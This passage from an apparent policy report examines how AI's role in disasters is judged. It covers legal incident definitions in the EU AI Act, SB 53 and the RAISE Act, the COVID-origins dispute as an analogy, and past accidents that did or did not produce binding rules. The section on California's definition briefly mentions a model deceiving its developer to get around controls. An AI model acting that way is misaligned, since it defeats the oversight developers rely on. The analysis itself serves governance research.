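The average also doesn't show how many people AI misled. In the example of 1,000 attempts, the 14 successes with AI might be the original 10 plus four more. But bad advice might instead have made five of the original 10 fail, while good advice let nine others succeed. The total and the RR of 1.4 would be the same, but nine of the 14 successes, or 64 percent, would have depended on AI. This may matter in practice, since Hong and colleagues found that the chatbots often gave wrong answers on one of the tasks. If the comparison is otherwise fair, the formula therefore gives the minimum share of successes that needed AI.

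The trial is more useful as a starting estimate, which evidence from the case can change. Suppose an analyst begins with a 29 percent chance that the attacker needed AI. His chat records then show that he failed repeatedly until the chatbot found his mistake. The analyst judges that such records would turn up in 80 percent of cases where AI was necessary and 20 percent where it was not. The updated chance is (0.29 × 0.8) ÷ (0.29 × 0.8 + 0.71 × 0.2), or 62 percent. The 80 and 20 percent figures are invented, and people dispute what such records mean in real cases, but the calculation shows how one good piece of evidence can outweigh the general estimate.

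Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate. Still, the figures help guard against overconfidence, because the trial can't prove either a developer's claim that its model made no difference or a campaigner's claim that the model caused the attack.

### What the law counts as an AI incident

Legal definitions differ in how much harm they require and how closely AI must be involved. Sidhu and colleagues compare the definitions in the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 of 2025 and New York's RAISE Act, along with unofficial ones such as that of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports. SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to developers of the most advanced models.

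| Definition | Harm required | AI's part |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | An alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment | An AI system is "implicated" |
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | One death or serious harm to one person's health is enough | An incident or malfunction of an AI system leads to it "directly or indirectly" |
| SB 53, "catastrophic risk" | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | The model contributes materially, for example through expert-level help with a biological weapon |
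| RAISE Act, earlier version | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | The model causes or materially enables the harm |

The final version of the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses California's definition of a "critical safety incident". That definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and three other kinds of event. Theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, counts if it leads to a death or even a single injury, and the same is true of losing control of a model. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls counts even if no one is injured, provided that it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly increases catastrophic risk.

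An outbreak that killed 30 people and seriously injured nobody else could be a serious incident in the EU, where one death and an indirect link to AI are enough, but it would probably not count in California. If it killed or seriously injured 80 people, it would pass the threshold in California and in New York's final law, but not in the earlier version of New York's law.

With 300 dead, the argument in California would be about the chatbot's role. SB 53 excludes information from a model if it is publicly available in a substantially similar form from other sources, so the developer's lawyers would look for a textbook or website with similar advice. This exclusion resembles the but-for test, although the statute's main standard is material contribution. The exclusion and the but-for test can conflict when a public source exists but the attacker would never have found it.

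An event that meets one of these definitions mainly triggers a duty to report. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU rules for high-risk systems allow 10 days after a death and two days after a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The developer usually has to judge first whether its own model was involved, and it has an incentive to conclude that it was not. California also exempts the reports from its public records law, so a report might do little to change the public account of the event.

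Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that thresholds should depend on what a rule is for. A low threshold makes sense for a reporting system meant to reveal problems early, while a high one makes more sense for drastic measures. They also point out that existing regulators may be able to deal with some of the risks such reports reveal without new powers over AI. In the outbreak example, a health or trade regulator might be able to tighten checks on laboratory suppliers under existing laws.

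Anyone forecasting "an AI disaster" should choose the definition in advance. The 300-death outbreak would qualify for the AI Incident Database as soon as somebody credibly alleged that the chatbot was involved, but it might never count under SB 53. Legislators can act on a story that no regulator has confirmed, so a better measure than either for forecasting the legislative agenda would be whether, within three months, at least half of the committee hearings on the outbreak considered AI as a cause.

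## Judging a case in which AI's part is disputed

After the imagined outbreak that killed 300 people, investigators might never agree on whether the chatbot made a difference. No government has yet had to respond to a catastrophe of that size while people argued for years over AI's role, so the best available comparison is the dispute over the origin of COVID-19. More than six years after the first cases, nobody has established whether the virus reached people from an animal or through a research accident, but the United States has still rewritten its rules on risky pathogen research twice.

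### How the dispute developed

In February 2020, 27 scientists signed a letter in *The Lancet* condemning "conspiracy theories" that COVID-19 had an unnatural origin. "The Proximal Origin of SARS-CoV-2," published in *Nature Medicine* the next month, concluded from the genome that nobody had built or deliberately manipulated the virus, and did not find any laboratory scenario plausible. In May 2021, 18 other scientists wrote in *Science* that a natural origin and a laboratory accident both remained viable explanations. That same month, President Biden gave the intelligence agencies 90 days to review the question.

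American agencies attach a confidence level to their judgements, which describes the quality of the information, not the probability of the conclusion. Low confidence usually means the information is fragmentary or its sources are doubtful. Moderate confidence means the information is credible but poorly corroborated, and high confidence requires good information from several sources. An agency that calls a laboratory accident "more likely" with low confidence therefore thinks the chance is above half, but has only weak evidence for that judgement.

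The table combines the public summary of the 2021 review, the 2023 count in Time, and a January 2025 memo described in U.S. Right to Know's *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study*. U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group, sued to get the memo.

| Body | 2021 | 2023 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | Laboratory, moderate confidence | Laboratory, moderate | Laboratory, moderate |
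| Department of Energy | Undecided | Laboratory, low | Laboratory, low |
| CIA | Undecided | Undecided | Laboratory, low |
| National Intelligence Council | Natural, low | Natural, low | Natural |
| Four unnamed agencies | Natural, low | Natural, low | Natural |
| One unnamed agency | Undecided | Undecided | Not disclosed |

The last column gives no confidence level for the natural origin because two agencies changed their confidence levels in some judgements and the government blacked out which ones.

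The agencies share much of their evidence, so their conclusions can't be counted as independent votes. According to Fox News' *House GOP and House Democrats' reports on COVID origins differ*, the FBI and the Energy Department reached their conclusions separately and for different reasons, which makes their agreement more informative. But the Energy Department had no authority to collect intelligence on the question and relied on other agencies, according to a 2023 memo quoted by Hart in *The Lab-Leak Memos*, a newsletter that favours the laboratory hypothesis. ASCP's *CIA Now Says SARS-CoV-2 Is More Likely To Have Been Leaked* (2025) notes that the CIA changed its assessment based on a review of existing information.

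The CIA announced its change days after John Ratcliffe became its director. According to Fortune (2025), he had already called a laboratory leak the only theory that science, intelligence and common sense supported. His arrival may explain the announcement, but his political influence is a poor explanation for the judgement, because the memo containing it is dated 17 January 2025, when Biden was still president.

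In June 2025, after more than three years of work, a WHO advisory group of 27 experts published *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2*. In *COVID's origins*, a comment in *Nature*, 23 of the group's original members wrote that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin. The group could not rule out a laboratory accident.

By then, the US government had taken a side. The White House's web page *Lab Leak* (April 2025) presents a laboratory accident as the true origin of COVID-19. In June 2026, Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, released documents under the title *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID* (ODNI, 2026). She accused Anthony Fauci, the former head of the US infectious disease institute, of lying to Congress and influencing the intelligence reviews. Fauci has denied misleading Congress. Çebi Demir (2026) reported in *US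 intelligence chief releases declassified COVID-19 records, alleges Fauci misled Congress* that nobody had independently verified the documents and that the agencies still had no definitive conclusion about the origin.

### The evidence for each hypothesis

The natural hypothesis is that the virus passed to people from a bat, perhaps through another animal, without any research being involved. The laboratory hypothesis covers both leaks from a laboratory and infections that researchers caught while collecting samples. It does not require anyone to have altered the virus, and almost all the US agencies judged that nobody had.

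Many of the earliest known patients had links to the Huanan market in Wuhan, which sold live wild animals. Researchers publishing in *Science* found two early lineages of the virus and inferred that it jumped from animals at least twice, according to an Arabic article that checks the White House's arguments (Al Jazeera, 2026). A single laboratory accident would not easily explain two jumps. However, nobody has found an infected animal from the market, and the market may only have spread an outbreak that began elsewhere.

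The case for a laboratory accident starts with the fact that the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which collected bat coronaviruses and experimented on them, is in the city where the outbreak began. US intelligence judged that some of the institute's researchers had probably not always taken adequate precautions. A May 2020 assessment by an American national laboratory apparently found that conditions in Wuhan were ripe for a leak, according to U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab’s conditions were ripe*. This shows that an accident could have happened, but the intelligence agencies reported in 2023 that they had no direct evidence that a specific accident had occurred or that the institute had held the virus or a close ancestor of it before the pandemic.

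The published evidence favours an animal origin for COVID-19, but that may be partly because scientists had more access to evidence from the Huanan market. Chinese researchers took samples throughout the market and published many of the results, whereas no independent team has examined the Wuhan Institute of Virology's full records. The same bias could affect an AI investigation, because commercial chatbots usually leave more records than open models.

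### Why nobody could settle it

The most useful data are missing. The WHO asked China for hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals on sale in Wuhan, and information about work and safety at the city's laboratories, but China did not provide them, according to Medical Laboratory Observer's *WHO takes action to better understand COVID-19* (2025). US intelligence officials wrote in their 2023 memo that evidence of the virus, or a close relative, in a Chinese laboratory would significantly support the laboratory hypothesis.

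China had reasons to withhold the data whether or not there had been a laboratory accident, because a badly regulated wildlife trade would also have embarrassed it. Its silence is therefore weak evidence of an accident. Suppose an analyst starts with a 30 percent chance of an accident, and thinks China would withhold the data in 95 percent of cases with an accident and 80 percent without one. The updated chance is (0.3 × 0.95) ÷ (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.8), or 34 percent. These numbers are invented, but similar ones would also change the estimate only slightly.

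The American government withheld information too. In the letter accompanying the intelligence memos, ODNI (2026) listed seven other agencies that had withheld parts of them, mostly to protect classified information. Some of that secrecy is probably justified, but it prevents outsiders from checking why the agencies disagree.

Several of the experts had interests at stake. The scientist who organised the *Lancet* letter led EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit group that had passed American grant money to the Wuhan institute, and the journal later published a fuller statement of his interests. In August 2026, David Morens, a former adviser to Fauci, pleaded guilty to trying to conceal emails about the pandemic's origins (Carlson and Stein, 2026, *Former Fauci adviser Dr. David Morens pleads guilty to concealing COVID-related records*). Although the plea doesn't show where the virus came from,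 it gave people who distrusted government scientists a documented reason to do so. Yet virologists are the people best qualified to judge much of the evidence.

Political parties then made the question part of a larger argument. House Republicans and Democrats issued differing reports. The Los Angeles Times article *Former Fauci adviser indicted for allegedly concealing communications related to COVID-19 research* (2026) connects the Morens case with a long-held Republican belief that the government covered up what it knew.

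Public opinion about the virus's origin moved far from expert opinion. When the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute surveyed 168 virologists, epidemiologists and other specialists around the end of 2023, they gave a natural origin an average probability of 77 percent and a research accident 21 percent. In March 2020, the Pew Research Center found that 43 percent of American adults thought the virus had arisen naturally and 29 percent thought somebody had made it in a laboratory. By the summer of 2021, a Politico and Harvard poll found that 52 percent thought it had leaked from a laboratory and 28 percent thought it had come from an infected animal. In an Economist/YouGov poll in early 2023, 66 percent believed it had come from a laboratory, including 85 percent of Republicans and 53 percent of Democrats.

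These polls used different questions, and "made in a laboratory" is a stronger claim than "leaked from one", so they show the trend only roughly. Still, by 2023, most people in both parties believed an explanation that specialists on average considered unlikely. A politician who wanted stricter laboratory rules could therefore find public support without waiting for scientists to agree.

### The rules that followed

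Well before COVID-19, American officials worried about experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. The government paused funding for some of these experiments in 2014 and replaced the pause with a review procedure in 2017. So it already had policy drafts, specialists and a long-running debate when the pandemic drew attention to the subject.

In December 2022, Congress barred the health department from funding research on potential pandemic pathogens in countries of concern. It then passed the COVID-19 Origin Act of 2023, which ordered the government to declassify intelligence on the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The House approved that act 419 to 0, so even members who disagreed about the pandemic's origin agreed to ask for the evidence.

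In May 2024, the Biden administration published a policy requiring institutions and funding agencies to review risky experiments more closely. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days and to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which broadly means experiments that make a pathogen more harmful or easier to spread.

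The replacement came more than ten months after that deadline. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* records that the White House science office approved it on 20 July 2026. The policy prohibits federal funding for research in the dangerous category and restricts work with certain foreign partners. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, it also no longer relies mainly on lists of pathogens and can apply to any biological agent. Institutions that break the rules can lose funding eligibility for up to five years.

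Scientists disagreed about the resulting rules. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the American Society for Microbiology, which warned that the broad categories would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks. Even some supporters of stricter rules feared that the vague wording would confuse researchers, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

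AI has a minor role in the policy. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a group from several agencies will monitor AI in biology, and that the policy does not ban funding for biological research that uses AI.

None of this required proof of a laboratory accident. If the experts' average estimate of 21 percent is right, and more than seven million people died, the expected toll from a research accident is about 1.5 million deaths. That is a strong reason to improve laboratory safety, even for someone who thinks an animal was the more likely source. A particular ban could still do more harm than good, because some of the prohibited research might help prevent deaths.

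### Whether a disputed origin prevents reform

Chatham House, a London research institute, studied three crises for lessons about AI: the financial crisis of 2007–2008, the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 and COVID-19. It concluded that crises are least likely to produce good governance when their origins are disputed, expertise is politicised, and people can blame particular actors. COVID-19 had all three features.

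This conclusion is too strong if it means that a disputed origin prevents regulation, because the United States did adopt new rules. It fits the American case much better if "productive" means prompt and lasting. The first new general policy came more than four years after the outbreak. Its replacement rests on an executive order, so a later president could withdraw it without Congress.

The rules were less partisan than the argument about the virus. The Biden and Trump administrations both tightened control over similar research, and Congress restricted foreign funding before either administration issued its policy. The parties differed more over the method, since Biden's policy relied on review and Trump's on prohibition. The dispute seems to have made the rules less stable, but both parties still wanted rules.

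Chatham House focused mainly on international cooperation, where its conclusion is more persuasive. China was very unlikely to accept an inspection system that treated one of its laboratories as the suspected source. But we can't tell from COVID-19 how much of the failure to cooperate came from the dispute over the virus's origin, because the WHO also had no power to enforce its rules and governments were competing for vaccines.

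The WannaCry cyberattack spread to more than 200,000 computers in a day and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Officials formally blamed a group linked to North Korea only later, yet Britain reformed how it handles cyber emergencies. The culprit's identity mattered little for those reforms because specialists understood how the attack worked, through a known software flaw, whereas people disagreed about the mechanism behind COVID-19.

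When AI's part in a disaster is disputed, agreement about what the model could do may therefore matter more than agreement about whether it helped the attacker. If independent testers show that the chatbot gives useful help with a dangerous task, legislators could justify a testing rule even if the developer proves that the attacker never received that help.

### Chat logs, model versions and who holds them

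Chat logs can be much better evidence than early virus samples. A sample lets scientists infer roughly when and how an infection began, while a log can record the attacker's exact question, the reply and the time of each. Investigators can sometimes find such records quickly. After a soldier blew up a truck outside a Las Vegas hotel on 1 January 2025, police announced within a week that he had used ChatGPT while planning the attack. OpenAI replied that the chatbot had provided only information already available on the internet. Both sides accepted that he had used it, so the only question left to dispute was whether it had mattered.

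A chat log does not show what the attacker did with the AI's answer, so investigators would need to compare the answer with his purchases, notes and failed attempts. They would also need to know what he could have found elsewhere, which they cannot learn from a chat log.

Testers would need the version of the chatbot that was in use at the time. Developers often change a chatbot's weights, its hidden instructions and the filters that block dangerous replies, sometimes without changing its name, so a test in September may not show what the chatbot would have answered in March. Chatbots can also answer the same question differently each time, so testers should repeat it perhaps a hundred times and report how often the reply was useful. If the developer has deleted the old version, testers would face a problem much like that of the missing early virus sequences from Wuhan.

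The developer holds most of this evidence and has a great deal to lose from it. The Wuhan institute was in a similar position, but a court can order a company in its own country to preserve evidence. In May 2025, an American judge in a copyright case brought by the *New York Times* ordered OpenAI to preserve chat records that it would otherwise have deleted. A similar order after an attack could protect the evidence within days. It would be much harder to enforce against a developer in a rival state, whose position would closely resemble the Wuhan institute's.

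A legal duty to hand over records would also make a refusal more informative. Without such a duty, a careful company might refuse on its lawyers' advice even if its chatbot was harmless, just as China might have withheld data in either case. Suppose the law requires disclosure, and 60 percent of developers whose model mattered would still refuse, but only 10 percent of the others would. If we start again from a 30 percent chance that AI mattered, a refusal would raise it to (0.3 × 0.6) ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1), or 72 percent.

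Courts cannot solve this problem in the same way for open-weight models, because the attacker may have destroyed the only log. Police then could not tell whether the attacker had used the model heavily or had downloaded it and ignored it. With no log to settle the dispute, opponents of open models would point to the download, and supporters would point to the lack of any record of a useful reply.

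Governments might, with good reason, keep a transcript secret because it contained instructions that another attacker could use. The public would then have to trust officials' summary of it, as with the blacked-out intelligence memos. Governments could partly solve this by letting independent specialists read the full record and publish their conclusions without the dangerous details.

Finding independent specialists would be difficult. Many of the people who best understand advanced models work for the developers, own shares in them or depend on them for access. A developer's competitors have an interest in blaming a rival, and advocates of regulation have staked their reputations on predicting harm. An inquiry could limit the damage to its credibility by publishing its specialists' interests at the start. If journalists discovered them years later, as happened with COVID-19, people who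 disliked the conclusion would have another reason to reject it.

### Early signs that the dispute will last

An analyst can look for most of these signs within the first two months:

- **Nobody can compel the main holder of evidence to release it.** This was true of China in 2020. For AI, it would apply to a foreign developer and, in practice, to an attacker who destroyed his computer.
- **Evidence has disappeared before independent investigators could copy it.** The analyst should ask whether anyone has preserved the chat logs, the exact model and its filter settings.
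- **Nobody can name an obtainable finding that would settle the question.** If both sides say that a particular log would change their minds and police have the log, the dispute may end soon.
- **Official bodies with similar evidence disagree, or agree only with low confidence.** A change of position without new evidence should count for little.
- **Leading experts turn out to have interests they did not disclose.** This matters most when few other people can assess the evidence.
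- **Party leaders commit themselves before investigators report.** A widening gap between the parties' voters in repeated polls would show that the public is following them.

The first two signs deserve the most weight because together they mean that no new evidence would appear, and new evidence can end a dispute even between committed opponents. Expert interests and party loyalty alone may only delay agreement. When both of the first two signs are present, an analyst should assume that the dispute will outlast the policy window and that the laws most likely to pass early are those both sides can support, such as rules on preserving logs or disclosing evidence. A ban that depends on one explanation is more likely to come late, by executive order, and to change with the next government.

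## Comparing the event with accidents that did and did not produce binding rules

After judging what people will believe about AI's part in a disaster, an analyst can look at how governments responded to similar disasters in the past. Six cases are useful: three nuclear accidents, the hole in the ozone layer, the 2008 financial crisis and the WannaCry cyberattack. Governments agreed on binding rules within months or a few years in some of these cases, but settled for voluntary plans or changed only their own laws in others.

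### Three nuclear accidents

On 28 March 1979, mechanical failures and operator errors led to a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Nobody died at the time and very little radiation escaped, but about 140,000 people left the area. The Option Space, a newsletter that examined past crises for lessons about AI, describes the response as mostly domestic. The American regulator reformed operator training and emergency planning, and that December the industry founded an institute to inspect its own plants. According to AI Impacts, a wiki, companies had already cancelled many planned reactors before the accident.

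Governments signed no treaty after Three Mile Island. In 1982 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-affiliated body for nuclear energy, started a programme to send experts to review plants when governments invited them. *Nuclear Power Safety*, a report by the US Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, lists 16 visits by April 1987, none of them to the United States or the Soviet Union.

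The United States saw a gap in international law, although *The Option Space* explains the lack of a treaty by saying that the accident revealed none. From 1981 to 1984, the United States tried to persuade other countries to negotiate a convention on emergency response to nuclear accidents. Many countries thought a convention would intrude on national matters, and some were content with voluntary guidelines. The IAEA's board asked for a group of experts in February 1982, according to the agency's *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident* (1984). The agency published a second set of guidelines, on warning other countries, in 1985.

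After the Chernobyl accident, governments adopted two treaties, one on early warning of nuclear accidents and one on assistance. A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and radioactive material spread across much of Europe. Soviet authorities evacuated about 116,000 people at first but did not officially notify the IAEA for two days, by which time workers at a Swedish plant had detected the radiation. The IAEA's board asked for the two conventions in May, experts from dozens of countries finished the drafts by mid-August, and governments adopted both on 26 September. Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions* records that the early-warning convention took effect a month later and the assistance convention in February 1987. The early-warning convention now has 136 parties, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification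 Convention)*.

The conventions apply only after an accident. Austria, Finland and West Germany wanted compulsory safety standards backed by inspections, but the United States and other countries with nuclear power insisted that safety was a national responsibility. Countries with nuclear weapons also kept weapons accidents out of the duty to warn. France and Italy feared that a government could still delay a warning by deciding that a leak was not significant for its neighbours. A treaty on the safety of the plants themselves took effect in October 1996, more than ten years after Chernobyl. Its main check is that countries review one another's safety reports.

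On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami led to three meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan, and more than 160,000 people fled. Fukushima and Chernobyl are both rated 7, the highest level on the international scale for nuclear accidents. Six months later, the IAEA's board approved a 12-point plan that encouraged more voluntary visits by foreign experts, as AFP's *Post-Fukushima UN 'action plan' approved* (2011) reported. The plan gave the agency no power to enforce safety. Canada told the board that people would see it as "a timid response", according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Agency's Board Adopts Safety Plan* (2011).

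Switzerland then proposed adding stricter design standards to the 1996 safety treaty, an amendment that would have needed a two-thirds majority. Opponents saw this as an issue of national sovereignty, a European diplomat said in elEconomista's *US, Europeans row over post-Fukushima nuclear safety step*. They also argued that ratification by national parliaments would take too long, according to The Japan Times' *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact* (2015). Russia and the United States were among the opponents, diplomats said in Reuters' *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact*. In February 2015, the treaty's members instead adopted a declaration of principles, which the conference president had offered when they could not agree on the amendment (IAEA, 2015).

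The European Union adopted binding rules after Fukushima. In July 2014 it amended its 2009 nuclear safety directive, and the European Parliament's *Community framework for the nuclear safety of nuclear installations* (2014) cites the accident as the reason for renewed attention to nuclear safety.

### Ozone, banks and ransomware

In 1974, two chemists proposed that CFCs, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. Chemical companies successfully opposed regulation for about ten years. In 1985, scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica, and governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. Countries have since phased out 98 percent of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990 levels.

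The Option Space credits this success mainly to earlier preparation. The UN Environment Programme had already built a framework for negotiations, and its director brokered compromises between governments. DuPont, a leading producer of CFCs, expected to profit from substitutes and dropped its opposition. The Reagan administration supported a strong treaty, although it generally disliked regulation. The treaty came a little over two years after the report of the hole, but 13 years after the original warning.

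The 2008 financial crisis wiped out more than $2 trillion in assets and brought down banks in many countries. Central banks and finance ministries already had the powers and staff to respond. The G20, a group of large economies, became the main forum for coordination, and in 2009 governments turned an existing committee of regulators into the Financial Stability Board. In July 2010, the United States passed the Dodd-Frank Act, a broad reform of financial regulation. Later that year, international regulators agreed on Basel III, a set of standards for how much capital banks must hold.

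Basel III binds banks only where governments write it into national law, as most major financial centres have. Because it is not a treaty, an analyst who counts only treaties would miss one of the largest regulatory changes of the past twenty years. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, the Chatham House paper on crises (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), also notes that poorer countries suffered from the financial crisis but had little influence over the new rules.

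WannaCry, the ransomware attack of May 2017, reached about 100 countries in a day and may have cost $8 billion worldwide. Britain made reforms, but governments agreed on very little internationally. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute this to the lack of any institution with authority over such an attack. They say the attack helped clarify which targets, such as hospitals, states should leave alone. However, UN experts had already written norms for state behaviour online in 2015, and those norms are voluntary.

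### Two lists of conditions

The Option Space found five conditions that make an international agreement more likely. Chatham House named four characteristics of the events most likely to lead to durable solutions.

| Question about the event | The Option Space | Chatham House |
|---|---|---|
| Can an existing body organise the response? | Yes, one with technical expertise and diplomatic standing | Yes, an institution or other means of coordination |
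| Do people agree on what happened? | The cause is clear | The problem is clear and undeniable |
| Who suffers? | Several countries | All major powers, equally |
| Do governments want to cooperate? | Their incentives are aligned | Not in the list, but the paper discusses incentives separately |
| Is a remedy ready? | A technical or policy solution exists | Not in the list, but the paper recommends drafting agreements beforehand |
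| Do people respect the experts? | Not in the list, but part of what made the IAEA useful | The field has established expertise |

The lists agree most closely on institutions. The Option Space argues that without the IAEA, the Chernobyl conventions would probably have taken years. The Soviet Union was already a member and might have refused to attend a conference that Western governments had called. The agency also had both nuclear experts and treaty lawyers. For comparison, the treaty banning landmines took 14 months, even though its supporters used a new, faster procedure.

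The lists differ most over who has to suffer. Chatham House argues that countries need to suffer equally, because governments can blame one another or claim an advantage when a crisis hits some countries harder. The financial crisis fits this argument well because all the major economies had failing banks at the same time.

After Chernobyl, governments adopted two conventions, one on warnings and one on assistance, even though the accident had not harmed their countries equally. Most of the radioactivity stayed in the Soviet Union, and much of the rest fell on Europe. The United States still signed both conventions on the day they were adopted, although the Senate had not ratified them by the following spring.

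A sense of shared risk may matter more for a treaty that imposes a heavier burden. A duty to report accidents requires little of a country until an accident happens there, but a limit on training AI models would most restrict the countries that are ahead. The United States and China would probably each need to believe that the next disaster could happen to them before accepting such a limit.

### Which condition was missing after Fukushima

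The table applies The Option Space's five conditions to the six cases. It splits Chernobyl by type of rule and Fukushima by who made the rules, because the results differed. The scores are judgements based on the histories above.

| Case | Institution | Clear cause | Cross-border harm | Governments aligned | Remedy ready | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly | Voluntary reviews |
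| Chernobyl: warning and assistance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two conventions in 5 months |
| Chernobyl: plant safety | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Treaty in force after 10 years |
| Fukushima: worldwide | Yes | Yes | Little | No | Yes | Voluntary plan in 6 months, declaration in 4 years |
| Fukushima: EU | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Binding directive in 40 months |
| Ozone hole | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Treaty in just over 2 years |
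| 2008 crisis | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Standards in about 2 years, then national laws |
| WannaCry | No | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | No new binding international rules |

After the Fukushima accident, there was an experienced institution, a known cause and a proposed amendment. But the accident did no serious harm outside Japan, and governments did not agree. Either of these could explain why the amendment failed.

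Agreement among governments seems to explain binding rules better than cross-border harm does. The United States opposed compulsory safety standards after Chernobyl too, when radiation crossed many borders. The EU adopted binding rules after Fukushima even though it did little direct harm in Europe. EU governments already had a directive to amend, and they could bind one another without waiting for every national parliament to ratify a treaty.

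The contrast between Chernobyl and Fukushima is therefore less puzzling than their equal severity ratings suggest. In 1986, governments quickly agreed to warn and help one another, but would not accept outside control over their plants. By 2011, they already had the conventions on warning and assistance, so the remaining demand was for the outside control they had refused in 1986. An analyst should compare the proposed rule, as well as the disaster, with earlier cases. The Chernobyl conventions are a useful precedent for a duty to report AI failures, while the ten-year wait for a safety treaty is a better precedent for inspections of AI companies.

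### How much the cases can prove

Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, but the table has only eight rows, and some of them describe the same accident. So the table can't show how much each condition matters or whether one can make up for the lack of another.

The choice of cases may also distort the result. The Option Space chose its main cases partly because they are well documented and often come up in discussions of AI governance, and because the amount of cooperation varied. A less famous accident that quickly led to a treaty, or one that met every condition but did not lead to a treaty, could change the result. The Option Space suggests acid rain, the 1973 oil shock and the 2007 cyberattacks on Estonia for future research. It also mentions the treaties on Antarctica and outer space, which governments negotiated before any major disaster there.

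The most serious problem is hindsight. Alignment among governments matches the results in every row of the table, but this is almost inevitable, because governments that adopt a rule must have agreed to it. The Option Space describes the Reagan administration's support for the ozone treaty as surprising, so an analyst in 1985 might well have scored alignment as "no". The cause of the ozone hole also looks clearer now than it did when governments signed the Montreal Protocol, because researchers were still collecting the measurements that tied the hole to CFCs.

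An analyst can reduce this problem by scoring a new disaster on a fixed date, perhaps one month after it happens, using only public statements and existing drafts. To score alignment, the analyst would ask whether the governments whose consent matters have said they would accept a particular rule. The analyst should keep the original scores even if a government later changes its mind, because otherwise nobody could tell whether the method works.

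The best evidence that a disaster can change governments' minds comes from comparing 1985 with 1986. By 1985, the IAEA had published the guidelines, and the United States had tried and failed to get a convention. In 1986, after the Chernobyl accident, governments adopted two. Soviet politics was also becoming more open, but it is hard to believe that governments would have moved so quickly without the accident. This is only one case, and The Option Space rightly calls its findings "a rough map of what might matter, not a predictive model".

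### Scoring two imagined AI disasters

Suppose grid operators in five EU countries use the same American AI system to balance supply and demand. The system wrongly disconnects major power lines, leaving 60 million people without electricity for four days, and some hospital patients die. In a separate disaster, an AI system that controls a chemical plant in Texas opens the wrong valve and kills 40 people.

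| Condition | Power failure: worldwide rule | Power failure: EU rule | Chemical plant: worldwide rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institution | No | Yes | No |
| Clear cause | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Cross-border harm | Yes | Yes | No |
| Governments aligned | No | Partly | No |
| Remedy ready | Partly | Partly | Partly |

For the power failure, the institution score depends on who would make the rule. The EU can pass binding laws and already regulates both electricity and AI. Wilkinson and colleagues describe UN efforts on AI, including a scientific panel and a dialogue, but the UN generally cannot overrule governments on technology. No other worldwide body has the IAEA's combination of technical staff, treaty lawyers and members from rival blocs.

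The cause is only partly clear. The operators' records would show which commands the system gave, but perhaps not why. Investigators might disagree over whether to blame the model, the way operators used it, or a hostile attack.

The event meets The Option Space's condition because the harm crosses borders. It does not meet Chatham House's condition because neither the United States nor China lost electricity. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that neither country currently has much reason to accept an enforceable agreement. The United States can regulate its companies at home, and China will not let outsiders examine confidential models. EU governments would be more willing, but those with ambitions in AI might resist broad limits.

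As a partial remedy, operators could return to manual control and governments could adapt existing incident-reporting rules. Nobody has yet shown how to guarantee that such a system will not fail again.

On these scores, a binding EU rule on AI in power grids seems likely, perhaps within two to four years. A worldwide agreement is much less likely. It would probably cover warning and assistance, like the agreements after Chernobyl, but would take longer than the five months those took because there would be no equivalent of the IAEA to draft it. Even the 14 months that the landmine treaty took would be an optimistic estimate. If the same failure had also cut power in the United States and China, alignment would score higher, at least for rules on critical infrastructure.

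Adding up the scores would be a mistake, because strength in one condition may not make up for weakness in another. For example, a software fix for the flaw behind WannaCry was available two months before the attack, but that did not help governments agree on rules.

The chemical plant accident has a clearer cause. American investigators could examine the valve, the plant's records and the AI system, and could legally compel the companies to provide evidence. But other governments could treat the deaths as an American problem, and no worldwide body would have a mandate to draft rules for AI in factories. The remedy score is "partly" because the plant could require a person to approve dangerous commands, though this would not help if that person approved them without checking.

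The closest precedent is Three Mile Island, which suggests that the event would lead to domestic reform but not a treaty. American regulators might require new safeguards, and companies might set up a body to inspect one another's systems. These reforms could still have international effects later. The institute that American nuclear companies founded in 1979 became the model for the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which the industry created after Chernobyl.

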